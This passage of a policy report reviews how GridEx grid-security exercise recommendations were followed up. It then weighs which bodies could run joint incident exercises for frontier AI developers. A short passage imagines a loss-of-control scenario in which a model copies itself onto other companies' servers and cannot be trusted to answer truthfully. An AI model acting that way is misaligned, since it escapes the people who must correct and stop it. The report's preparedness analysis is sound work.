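NERC can improve the GridEx website or move a planning meeting by itself, but most of its recommendations require action by utilities, gas and phone companies, trade associations, and the American and Canadian governments. NERC could turn some of them into binding standards for utilities, but that usually takes a year or more and needs the industry's vote. It has to rely on persuasion for the rest.

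### Who takes on the work

The executives and officials from the tabletop meet again the following March to review the recommendations. The ESCC and its government counterpart, the Energy Government Coordinating Council, then assign the work to companies and agencies. An executive who has agreed to a recommendation in front of colleagues will probably find it harder to ignore. But seeking agreement also gives each company or department a chance to soften a recommendation that would cost it money.

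The arrangements after the 2015 exercise were looser. NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx III Report* (2016) lists groups that should coordinate their efforts to address the recommendations, including three NERC committees, the ESCC, the trade associations and two forums in which companies share good practice. NERC did not make any single group responsible for a particular recommendation, so each could assume that another was dealing with it.

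In its 2022 report on the 2021 exercise, NERC promised an action plan, an owner for each recommendation and status updates. This is close to the Department of Homeland Security's guidance, under which an improvement plan lists each correction, the organisation responsible, and the start and finish dates. NERC does not appear to have published any updates. The ESCC and government agencies may have received them privately, and there are good reasons not to publish a list of unrepaired weaknesses. But without even a summary, outsiders can't tell which recommendations were completed and which were abandoned.

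The E-ISAC was working on another action plan after the 2023 exercise. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reports that Manny Cancel told reporters lessons are of no use "if we don't put them into practice", and that several companies had already begun to implement some of the recommendations. That is encouraging, but Cancel headed the organisation that runs the exercise, he was speaking only months after play ended, and the companies had only started the work.

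Follow-up also competes with the next exercise for staff time. Texas RE (2024) describes Jesse Sythe as managing the whole GridEx programme at the E-ISAC, including planning the exercise, delivering the training and following up on recommendations. The executives approved the 2023 recommendations in late March 2024, and eleven months later the E-ISAC was holding the midterm planning meeting for GridEx VIII.

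Utilities and grid operators also follow up on their own lessons. In slides on GridEx IV, PJM (2017) planned to collect lessons from its staff and outside participants, send them to NERC, and work them into its emergency procedures and its annual security exercise in 2018. This order makes sense because PJM could use the 2018 exercise to test the new procedures. The slides don't record whether PJM carried out the plan. PJM also concluded that its region "stood resilient" because of operators' decisive actions, but it was judging its own region's performance in a simulated attack.

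Some of this work has a legal deadline. A utility that counts GridEx as its CIP-008 test must record lessons, update its incident response plan, and tell everyone with a role in the plan what has changed, all within 90 days. NERC's recommendations to the industry as a whole have no comparable deadline.

### Six recommendations since 2015

The table follows six recommendations through successive exercises. NERC's wording changed from one report to the next, so deciding whether a recommendation recurred takes some judgement.

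| Recommendation | Raised | Main owners | Action | Recurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup communications | 2015 | Utilities, phone companies, E-ISAC, governments | Utilities test backup links; reviewing them was an objective in 2025 | Yes, in 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 |
| Access to classified information | 2015 | Federal agencies | Help with security clearances; unclassified warnings based on secret intelligence | Unclear |
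| Consultation on emergency orders | 2017 | Department of Energy, ESCC | Department published procedures in January 2018 | Yes, at later tabletops |
| Coordination with gas suppliers | 2015 | Electricity and gas companies, their regulators | Gas companies joined the 2025 exercise | Yes, in 2019 and 2021 |
| Cyber mutual assistance | 2015 | ESCC | Programme began in 2016 | Not as a missing service |
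| Support for small utilities | By 2023 | E-ISAC, trade associations | Lighter versions of GridEx in 2025 | Too early to tell |

The actions in the table are not necessarily results of GridEx. For example, in 2015 Congress gave the energy secretary the power to issue emergency orders directing grid companies during an attack, and required the Department of Energy to write procedures for those orders. The department published a draft in 2016, and the procedures came out two months after the 2017 tabletop. The exercise was not the reason the department wrote them, though it may have helped companies prepare for them.

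Participants in the 2015 tabletop said the industry would need intelligence about further attacks while it was still repairing damage from the first. A utility sending crews into a wrecked substation wants to know whether the attackers plan to come back. The law that created the emergency orders also directed the energy secretary to help key people at grid companies get security clearances faster. Clearances solve only part of the problem, because a chief executive who hears a classified warning may not be allowed to repeat it to the shift supervisor who has to act on it.

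The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, which the E-ISAC manages, handles this differently. Participating utilities send data about traffic on their office networks to a national laboratory, where analysts compare it with classified intelligence and send back warnings that people without clearances can read. The programme began before the 2015 exercise, so it is another useful measure that GridEx did not produce.

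Coordination with gas suppliers has improved more slowly. In the survey after the 2015 exercise, more utilities than in 2013 said they had practised communicating very well with their Reliability Coordinator, the E-ISAC and the government. The figure for communicating with other critical industries did not improve, and NERC said future exercises should pay more attention to them. NERC made specific recommendations about gas suppliers after the 2019 exercise and returned to the subject after the 2021 one, yet no gas-only company registered in 2023. Gas companies took part in 2025.

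The available evidence on small utilities is about attendance. SecurityWeek (2025) quotes Michael Ball of the E-ISAC as saying that the 2025 rise in participation among smaller utilities and Canadian partners was a response to recommendations in earlier exercise reports. Higher attendance does not necessarily mean that small utilities are better defended, and the next exercise will show whether the newcomers return.

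### How cyber mutual assistance began

American utilities have helped one another after storms for decades. When a hurricane brings down thousands of poles, line crews drive in from other states, and the damaged utility pays their costs. The crews can start work quickly because poles and wires are similar everywhere.

The industry had no equivalent for cyber attacks in November 2015, when 32 executives and officials spent six hours on the GridEx III tabletop exercise. Government participants included the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command. NERC reported that the industry's ability to analyse malware was limited, unlike its ability to respond to storms. NERC expected the necessary expertise to come from software suppliers, control system manufacturers or the government.

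A month later, on 23 December 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing circuit breakers by hand. Repairing the computer systems took much longer, and the companies were still running parts of their networks manually weeks later.

In early 2016, the ESCC set up a task force to create a mutual assistance programme for cyber emergencies. The council has credited both exercises and attacks abroad for the idea, and the Ukrainian attack certainly made it more urgent. But the executives had identified the gap before the attack, and some of the people who had discussed it were in a position to act on it. They also looked to other utilities for help, which NERC had not included in its list of likely helpers.

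### How a company calls for help

A company joins the programme by signing a confidentiality agreement with the other members and naming a coordinator. Membership is free, voluntary and open to investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities, gas companies and regional grid operators, including Canadian ones.

Suppose a utility finds malware on the servers that run its control room displays. Its coordinator contacts other members and describes the help it needs, perhaps three people who know the server manufacturer's software and can rebuild a server from a clean copy. No member has to help, and each decides whether it can spare anyone. The companies then agree on the terms, including who pays. The helpers may advise by phone, examine files remotely or travel to the site. A member can also ask for help before an expected attack, for example by asking how others are blocking new malware that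 is spreading.

Signing the confidentiality agreement in advance probably saves the most time. Otherwise, the utility's lawyers might spend the first day of an attack negotiating what outsiders could see. NERC's standards could also cause delay, because they normally require background checks and training before anyone gets access to important control systems. However, they allow exceptions in "exceptional circumstances", which NERC defines to include the use of a mutual assistance agreement and a cyber incident that requires emergency help.

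The programme grew quickly, to more than 140 companies by about 2018 and later to more than 170. Its members serve roughly four-fifths of American electricity customers, so most of the big utilities belong, but they are still a small share of the country's utilities. The small utilities outside the programme are the least likely to have their own malware specialist.

There is much less public evidence that companies have used it. Members can exchange information under its confidentiality agreement during a cyber scare, but there appears to be no detailed public account of one utility sending specialists to remove malware from another's systems. A company that received such help would have little reason to announce it. Few members may have needed help, since no cyber attack is known to have caused a large blackout in North America, and big companies often have contracts with private firms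 that respond to them.

The programme could also fail in the kind of emergency GridEx simulates. When a hurricane hits one region, crews elsewhere are free to travel, but if attackers spread malware through a product that many utilities use, every company may want to keep its specialists at home. Visiting specialists also know less about the host utility's network than visiting line workers know about its poles. The programme will therefore probably work best when an attack seriously damages a few companies and the rest have time to help.

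Even so, cyber mutual assistance is the clearest lasting result of a GridEx recommendation. The exercise exposed the lack of such a service, the ESCC created one within about a year, and it has since grown. The chief executives did not need a new law or much money. They had authority over the specialists they offered to lend, and they already had a model in storm assistance.

### Why backup communications keep coming back

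After the 2015 exercise, some utilities reported that their everyday communications and assigned staff roles would not be enough in a large attack. NERC recommended that organisations test their backup equipment, and gave satellite phone capacity as an example of what the exercise had let them check.

Two years later, GridEx IV led to a recommendation that the E-ISAC get its own backup radio system to reach its members in the worst emergencies, according to E&E News' *Grid overseer warns of threats after GridEx*. Sharla Artz of the Utilities Technology Council, which represents utilities on telecommunications, expected the industry to pay close attention to communications that year. NERC still called for closer coordination with communications providers after the 2019 exercise, more resilient communication systems after the 2021 one, and ways to maintain voice and data links after the 2023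 one. ThreatBeat reports that the 2025 recommendations include better processes for Reliability Coordinators and the ESCC to communicate in a large emergency.

These recommendations differ in difficulty. A utility can test a satellite phone in an afternoon, whereas it may need years to build a network that keeps carrying data between control rooms during a blackout. Some of the repetition could therefore mean that utilities dealt with the easier parts of the problem and later exercises revealed harder ones. But reviewing primary and backup communications was still an objective of GridEx VIII, ten years after NERC had told organisations to test them.

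NERC has dealt with the part of the problem that falls under its standards. The main control rooms must have a backup way of talking to one another that doesn't share infrastructure with their everyday one. Staff must test it at least once a month and, if it fails, start arranging a repair or replacement within two hours. Most of these requirements took effect in October 2015, a month before GridEx III. They don't cover a chief executive's call to a cabinet department, or a utility's call to the county sheriff or a gas supplier.

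Those calls need working equipment at both ends. A utility can buy satellite phones for its own managers, but it cannot make a pipeline company buy them, keep them charged and keep the numbers up to date. Phone companies have batteries and generators at many sites, but in a long blackout they need fuel deliveries or power from the utility that is trying to call them.

Radio frequencies are also outside NERC's control. NERC can recommend resilient communications every two years, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides which frequencies utilities can use. In the spring of 2020, the FCC opened the 6 gigahertz band, which many utilities use for microwave links between their sites, to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices, despite utilities' warnings about interference. Within three weeks, it made a decision that helped utilities by allowing broadband in part of the 900 megahertz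 band, which several of them have since used to build private wireless networks.

### Does NERC fix what it controls?

This record may be uneven because NERC quickly fixes things it controls, such as dates, materials and access to its website, while recommendations that need money, new laws or other industries progress slowly. The E-ISAC's portal for sharing threat information supports this explanation. In 2015, the exercise copy of the portal could not keep up with the number of messages from utilities, according to E&E News' *Grid attack exercise exposes threat-sharing issues*. Urgent posts quickly disappeared under newer ones. NERC replaced the portal in December 2017, which it could do without anyone else's permission.

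But the new portal took 25 months and arrived a month after GridEx IV, so players in that exercise still had the old one.

Other problems under NERC's control have lasted longer. After GridEx III, NERC recommended a firm schedule for delivering materials and suggested that planning begin in September or October of the year before the exercise. Planning now starts earlier, but planners have continued to complain about late materials.

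NERC has also struggled to get lessons back from participants. In 2015 it received 25 reports of lessons learned, from about 24 percent of the utilities that took an active part, and planned to ask companies why they were reluctant to share them. No more than a third of organisations answered the surveys after the 2021 and 2023 exercises. A utility's lawyers may decide whether it responds.

Incident reporting has arguably become more complicated. Participants in 2015 described the industry's reporting tools as repetitive, slow and lacking feedback to the people who most needed the information. A NERC task force had already recommended simplifying the tools in May 2013. They included a Department of Energy form and several tools that were mostly NERC's responsibility: reports under two NERC standards, a messaging system for Reliability Coordinators and the E-ISAC portal. Since then, NERC has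 extended CIP-008 to cover attempted attacks and, on FERC's orders, added a second recipient for the reports. In 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write another reporting rule for critical infrastructure. Each requirement gives someone useful information, but together they give control rooms more forms to complete during an attack.

Cyber mutual assistance is the opposite kind of counterexample, because the ESCC set it up quickly even though NERC did not control it. A better explanation may be that recommendations get carried out when the people who agree to them can do the work with their own staff and budgets. The chief executives on the ESCC could lend each other specialists, but they could not reorganise the gas industry or allocate radio frequencies. This fits the six recommendations better, though six cases are too few to establish it. It also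 doesn't explain the late materials, which seem more likely to have been caused by a shortage of E-ISAC staff.

The law has sometimes changed within about a month of a tabletop. The 2015 tabletop discussed companies' liability if they broke environmental or other rules to restore power. Fifteen days later, the president signed the law that protects utilities from penalties when an emergency order forces them to break certain rules. Congress passed the law on police powers against drones a month after the 2025 tabletop.

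GridEx caused neither of these changes. Congress had been working on both laws well before the exercises, and it passed each one before NERC published its report on that year's exercise. The speed of the changes is therefore weak evidence of how Congress responds to a GridEx recommendation.

Drones had been part of GridEx for ten years by then. In the first move of GridEx III, utilities received reports of break-ins at substations and of drones watching their sites. The E-ISAC ran a drone detection pilot at substations and power stations and published the results in 2022. A flyer from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) summarises the advice, which is to record the legitimate drone flights near a site so that unusual ones stand out, share the data with the police, train staff every year and hold an annual tabletop exercise on response times. Utilities could do all of this themselves,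 but they could not bring a drone down because only four federal agencies could intercept one then.

Utility Dive reported that after the 2025 exercise, NERC still described a "growing concern" among grid owners and operators about drone attacks and about their own ability to protect critical sites. NERC's latest recommendation was to clarify what technology and help companies can use. The new law gave utilities no powers of their own, but agencies could carry out this recommendation without waiting for Congress. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, may do more than the exercise to speed this up. The Department of Homeland Security reportedly urged American energy companies to increase security after Iran had used drones successfully against US forces.

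### Attacks on real substations

Real attacks are the best test of whether practice helps, and several have taken place since GridEx began. On 16 April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. Operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month. In March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November, 19 months after the attack.

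GridEx simulated break-ins at substations in 2011 and attacks on the grid in November 2013, seven months after the Metcalf attack. The second exercise may have added to the pressure for a standard. But FERC acted after a real attack had alarmed Congress and the press, and no GridEx recommendation appears to have produced a binding standard so quickly.

On 3 December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to about 45,000 customers. Duke Energy restored power to the last of them four days later, after repairing or replacing large pieces of equipment. Four days may be fast for that much damage, but crediting GridEx would require knowing what Duke had practised, what it changed afterwards and how long the repairs would otherwise have taken. No public evaluation appears to answer these questions.

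The fairest test would compare utilities that regularly take part in GridEx with similar utilities that don't, and measure how quickly each group warned its neighbours and restored power in real emergencies. Large companies with good security teams are more likely to join, so a simple comparison would make GridEx look more effective than it is. A researcher could reduce this bias by comparing the same utilities before and after their first exercise. NERC keeps the names of participants confidential, so it would have to run the study itself or give an outside researcher access under strict conditions.

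### Storms and the pandemic

Winter storms have tested the recommendations on gas more severely than any attack has. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations and gas facilities across Texas. The state's grid operator ordered cuts of as much as 20,000 megawatts, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed afterwards were not on utilities' lists of sites to protect from the cuts. Some lost power as a result, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations.

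The storm came 15 months after executives had worked through a combined attack on gas and electricity at the 2019 tabletop. That scenario was set in the north-east, and the two industries had little time to change, so it would be unfair to call the blackout a failure of GridEx. Still, a utility does not need a new law to ask local gas companies which of their sites need power, and participants in a joint drill should raise that kind of question within the first hour.

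The same dependence caused trouble again in December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott cut gas production and forced utilities in the south-east to turn off customers' power. FERC and NERC then called for legislation to create reliability rules for the gas system. No body like NERC writes binding reliability standards for the gas industry, so nobody can require a pipeline company to follow a GridEx recommendation.

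Some power companies have also failed to fully follow voluntary recommendations made after real disasters, so GridEx recommendations are not unusually easy to ignore. After a freeze in Texas and the south-west in February 2011, FERC and NERC advised power station owners to protect their equipment against cold. Many did not do enough, and similar equipment froze in 2021. NERC then wrote mandatory standards for cold weather.

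Communication between executives and the government has improved in at least one way: the ESCC held calls before Winter Storm Fern, the first time it had done so ahead of a winter storm. The calls used the channel that the tabletop is meant to strengthen, and executives who have met in exercises probably find such calls easier to arrange. But the industry had also been through two disastrous winter storms in the previous five years, which would be reason enough to start calling early.

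The pandemic began four months after GridEx V. Chief executives and federal officials held regular calls through the ESCC, and the council published shared guidance on protecting control room staff and keeping repair crews at work. The grid stayed reliable. Some of those on the calls had probably met at the GridEx V tabletop, but executives and officials had also worked together on hurricanes, and many utilities had written pandemic plans during earlier flu scares. The pandemic tested the relationships more than the plans, because GridEx V participants had practised responding to an attack on equipment, whereas the pandemic threatened staff.

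### What government auditors have examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined grid security several times. In August 2019, it reported that the Department of Energy did not have a complete strategy for cyber risks to the grid. It also criticised how FERC-approved standards set the threshold for giving control systems the strongest protection. The threshold depended largely on facility size, and FERC had not fully assessed the risk of attackers hitting many smaller facilities at once.

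GridEx had been simulating coordinated attacks on widely separated targets since 2011, but the GAO's finding suggests that eight years of exercises had not led FERC to reconsider this threshold. One reason may be that the E-ISAC is kept separate from the rest of NERC. This separation encourages utilities to speak openly, but it can also make it harder for weaknesses players find to reach the people who write the standards.

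In March 2021, the GAO reported that the Department of Energy's plans did not fully address attacks on local distribution networks. Many of the utilities that join GridEx own such networks, but NERC's standards mostly don't cover them.

Neither audit measured whether GridEx had improved anyone's response to an attack. The GAO could audit the government's share of the follow-up without observing the exercise. It could ask the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security for every GridEx recommendation assigned to them since 2017, along with the name of the official responsible for each and proof of what that official did. To test backup communications, it could also ask each department to phone a utility's chief executive without using the ordinary network.

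## Who could run recurring exercises among AI developers

GridEx has lasted since 2011 partly because NERC already existed and could run it. NERC could reach every large utility, pay its exercise staff from charges on electricity customers, and use the ESCC to bring together chief executives and officials. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no comparable organisation. They would have to create one, or an existing body would have to take on work largely new to it.

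### What an organiser needs

The organiser needs enough standing with every major developer to get them all to take part. When important Reliability Coordinators stayed away from the first GridEx, utilities had to make up the coordinators' side of the conversation. An exercise with hundreds of participants can still work if a few are absent. One absence would matter more among six AI developers, and the missing company may be the one whose model would cause a real emergency.

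Secure funding matters because the follow-up takes longer than the exercise. It also matters because an organiser that relies on yearly donations from participants has to consider how they will react to a hard scenario or an embarrassing finding. A utility that dislikes a GridEx report can't cut the E-ISAC's budget by leaving the exercise.

GridEx also has a channel to government through the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), and rules that protect what companies reveal. AI developers would need protection from one another as well as from regulators and courts, because the other participants would be their main competitors.

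Companies also need a reason to keep taking part. Utilities can count GridEx towards a required test, and small ones get a scenario they could not have written themselves. Large AI developers can easily write their own scenarios, but they can't find out alone how a rival, a cloud company or a government department would respond to one.

### Exercises held so far

On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to discuss a simulated cyber attack involving an AI-enabled system.

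The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department helped with the exercise, according to CyberScoop (2024). The participating companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) adds Nvidia to the list. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from a typical hack. OpenAI was the only one of these companies whose main business was training frontier models, so the exercise was mostly for frontier developers' suppliers, partners and customers.

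Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco that September. The scenario was an attack on an AI system in financial services. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and infrastructure operators used the exercise to test a draft guide to sharing information about such incidents. CISA published the finished guide, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January 2025. It drew on about 150 specialists to write the guide and promised to update it regularly.

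CISA also published the scenario from the first exercise, but apparently no after-action report on either exercise. The playbook covers what information a company should share and with whom, but not how long participants took to decide that they had an incident or whether they disagreed about who should act.

In both exercises, an attacker targeted an AI system. Neither appears to have simulated loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A company that finds an intruder in its network knows whom to remove, but if its own model is copying itself to other companies' servers, staff must first work out which copies exist, who can shut each one down, and whether the model's answers are true.

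Research groups have run exercises closer to this subject. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has run a game in which participants play the US president's senior security advisers during cyber attacks by AI agents that nobody controls. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has run more than twenty games in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. These games help people think through strategy, but they don't test an AI company's real shutdown procedure or contact list, because the players are usually acting out somebody else's job.

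The companies also prepare privately. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have worked through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyber attack that cut off banking, internet connections, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the planning Curi describes is about the political aftermath, especially how to educate Congress and shape the laws that would follow.

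The main frontier developers do not appear to have held a joint exercise on loss of control. Many of the insiders Curi spoke to expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, or by October 2027. The first GridEx took eight months to plan, so an organiser that wanted to hold an exercise before then would have to start almost immediately.

### A few rivals instead of hundreds of utilities

Far fewer organisations would need to take part in an exercise among AI developers than in GridEx. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said that it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Six developers form 15 pairs, compared with 68,265 among the 370 organisations in GridEx VIII, so an organiser could test in one morning whether each developer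 can reach every other.

The small number of developers also makes it practical to control the exercise centrally. One team could give six developers the same events at the same time, put an observer in each company and compare their responses directly.

The small number of AI developers makes anonymity almost impossible. If the organiser reported that five of six developers warned the others within an hour and the sixth took nine hours, each company would know its own time, and most employees in the industry could probably guess which company was slow. Publishing averages would hide less than it does for utilities. The organiser may have to publish recommendations for the whole group and give each company its own results privately.

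AI developers have little tradition of mutual aid like the utilities' storm assistance. Most utilities serve separate territories, so they don't lose customers by lending line crews. AI developers, however, sell similar products to the same people. If a developer has to withdraw its model, its customers can quickly switch to a competitor, so the developer has a reason to stay quiet and the competitor has little reason to help.

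AI developers do have some common interests. In a recent attack on South Korean financial organisations, a hacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell the data, Curi reports, citing the security firm CrowdStrike. Each developer could see only the part of the crime involving its own product. If developers exchanged warnings, they could recognise an attacker who moves between models, much as neighbouring utilities can recognise that several odd break-ins belong to one attack.

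Trade secrets are a bigger problem for AI developers than for the electricity industry. Electrical transformers work much the same way everywhere, but an AI developer's rivals most want to know its training methods and what its unreleased models can do. An AI scenario doesn't need to describe any real company's model, but players could still reveal a lot by calling an event unrealistic. If an engineer says that no current model could do something, competitors learn about the limits of the models at that engineer's company.

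### Competition law

American law allows competitors to cooperate on security but is much stricter about agreements to restrict production or delay a product. Players in a loss-of-control exercise might want to discuss such an agreement, and may decide that every developer should stop training similar models until someone understands the failure. Even if that pause is sensible, a lawyer could reasonably object to competitors agreeing to it among themselves.

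An organiser can reduce the antitrust risk by using a written agenda, having a competition lawyer in the room, and leaving any decision about a joint pause to a government official. Each company would explain what it could stop and how quickly, and the official would decide whether to order or request a pause. Companies have more legal protection when they obey a lawful order than when they agree privately to pause.

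A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust liability for exchanging cyber threat information, though Congress let it lapse for six weeks in 2025. Congress meant the exemption for information such as the technical signs of malware. It would not obviously cover a conversation about when each company plans to release its next model.

CISA has also created a council called ANCHOR-CI to replace the federal partnership council that the Trump administration closed (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, July 2026). Its charter omits the liability protections that industry had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC represents companies that want those protections back, but its summary matches the worries of electricity companies' lawyers.

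AI developers would join this system with a further disadvantage, because AI is not one of the 16 industries the federal government designates as critical infrastructure. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it, with CISA as the lead agency for cyber threats. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) notes that designation brings federal help with incident response and threat intelligence, often free. Designation would probably also lead to a council of AI executives like the ESCC, which an organiser could use to reach them.

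### No established overseer

NERC worked on a voluntary basis for almost four decades before it gained legal powers. AI developers answer to several newer authorities. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government works with developers through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, since October 2026, through a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

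AI developers have no long-established regulator, which makes an exercise easier in one respect. Utilities' lawyers worry that NERC will learn about violations through an exercise, but many of the rules that might apply to AI developers have not been written yet. An organiser that starts now can agree on confidentiality before companies and enforcers come to distrust each other. However, nobody has clear authority to settle the questions the exercise raises, and a company might receive conflicting requests from two departments and a state.

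### The candidates

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. This confidential arrangement already covers most of the companies an exercise would need, so the forum could probably convene them sooner than anyone else.

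The forum's members fund it, though, and could veto a scenario that made one of them look bad. In 2024 they did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. A trade body can still run a useful exercise. Since 2011, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association has organised Quantum Dawn, a series of exercises in which competing banks practise for cyber attacks and regulators take part. But the banks already had powerful regulators when the series began, so they could not escape regulatory scrutiny by leaving the association.

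The closest equivalent to the E-ISAC would be the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Trump administration proposed in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director would be responsible for it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The AI information-sharing centre had apparently not opened by early December 2026, 16 months after the plan. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would finish.

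IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing information-sharing centres instead of creating another. IT-ISAC is the information technology industry's centre, so it has an interest in the answer. Its argument has merit for ordinary cyber attacks, since a hospital that loses an AI scheduling tool to hackers needs to talk to other hospitals. But a developer that can't stop its own model has a problem that only a few other companies would understand, and it might not want to describe that problem to an IT industry group with a much wider membership.

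*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre after Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking abilities. Fusion centres bring analysts from different organisations together to compare what they know. One for AI could supply realistic material for exercise scenarios. Companies might be less willing to rehearse their mistakes there if intelligence or law enforcement agencies ran it.

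### Government agencies as organisers

CISA has the most relevant experience. It ran the two AI tabletops and also runs Cyber Storm, which brought together about 200 organisations for three days in March 2022, according to CISA (2022). It can also bring in operators of power, water and phone networks, which an AI emergency might damage.

CISA's political position is weaker. Geller reported in October that the agency was absent when the White House set up its AI task force (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group, and experts warned that its absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026). Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that choosing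 one lead agency for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war. An organiser would probably need both CISA's exercise staff and the task force's access to the president.

CAISI knows much more about frontier models, because it tests them. Developers have a practical reason to stay on good terms with it, and its place in the Commerce Department gives it a route to a cabinet secretary. But some bills before Congress would give it or a neighbouring office enforcement powers. Companies that spoke freely to CAISI in 2027 might then worry that what they said could be used against them.

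Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, and the government is offering its expertise to companies and other countries. The latest British budget put another £500 million into programmes that include frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute has the skills to write a good scenario. But most of the developers are American, and the US government may object if a foreign agency learns about their security failures first. The institute would therefore be better as a partner than as the sole organiser.

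### An independent nonprofit or a statutory body

A nonprofit research organisation could write a harder scenario than the industry would choose for itself and publish results the industry might not welcome. It could not fine anyone, which should make companies more candid. Developers could give it access under a contract that limits what it may disclose.

A nonprofit can't make a cabinet secretary attend, and a contract does not protect the records from a court order. Funding is also a problem, because developers who pay for the exercises can threaten to stop, and a foundation may lose interest after the first one, just when someone needs to check the recommendations. Several years of funding paid in advance would solve much of this, because no participant could cut off the organiser's funding over one report.

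A new body with delegated legal powers would, in theory, be in the strongest position. Congress could pass a single law that requires developers to join, funds the body through a levy, and protects exercise records. The law could also let the body negotiate with companies under a federal agency's supervision, which would reduce the antitrust risk. But the body would take years to set up, and AI developers would have the same worry about it that utilities already have about NERC.

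| Candidate | Standing with developers | Funding | Channel to government | Protection of information | Reason to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Good with members | Members' fees | Informal | Agreement among members | Companies shape the exercise |
| AI-ISAC | None yet | Undecided | Planned from the start | Depends on its charter | Useful warnings between exercises |
| CAISI or the UK institute | Good, through model testing | Public budgets | Direct | Weaker if it becomes an enforcer | Good relations with government |
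| Independent nonprofit | Must earn it | Grants or contracts | By invitation | Contracts only | Quality of the exercise |
| New statutory body | Compulsory if Congress chooses | Possible levy | Set by law | Can be set by law | Legal duty |

No candidate meets every requirement today, but several candidates could divide the work. The Frontier Model Forum could recruit its members and collect the money for three exercises in advance. A nonprofit could write the scenario, place the observers and control the report. Companies could remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details from the report. CAISI could invite the officials and any developers outside the forum, without receiving individual companies' results. If an AI-ISAC opens with a reliable budget, it could later take over the nonprofit's part.

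If organisations divide the work, each can blame another when a recommendation stalls, as the committees that shared responsibility after GridEx III could have done. The contract should therefore name one person to publish the list of unfinished recommendations.

### Industry bodies as a permanent home

NERC is one of several American bodies through which an industry partly regulates itself. Another is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry created in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it tells the other companies' chief executives how each plant did. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the results when it sets premiums.

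INPO can't fine a company or close a station, and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania its peer pressure worked much better after a public regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the station's management for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the station in March 1987 after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

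The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has more formal power. Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud although his brokerage was a member, which critics cite as evidence that an industry regulator can be too deferential to prominent people in its own trade.

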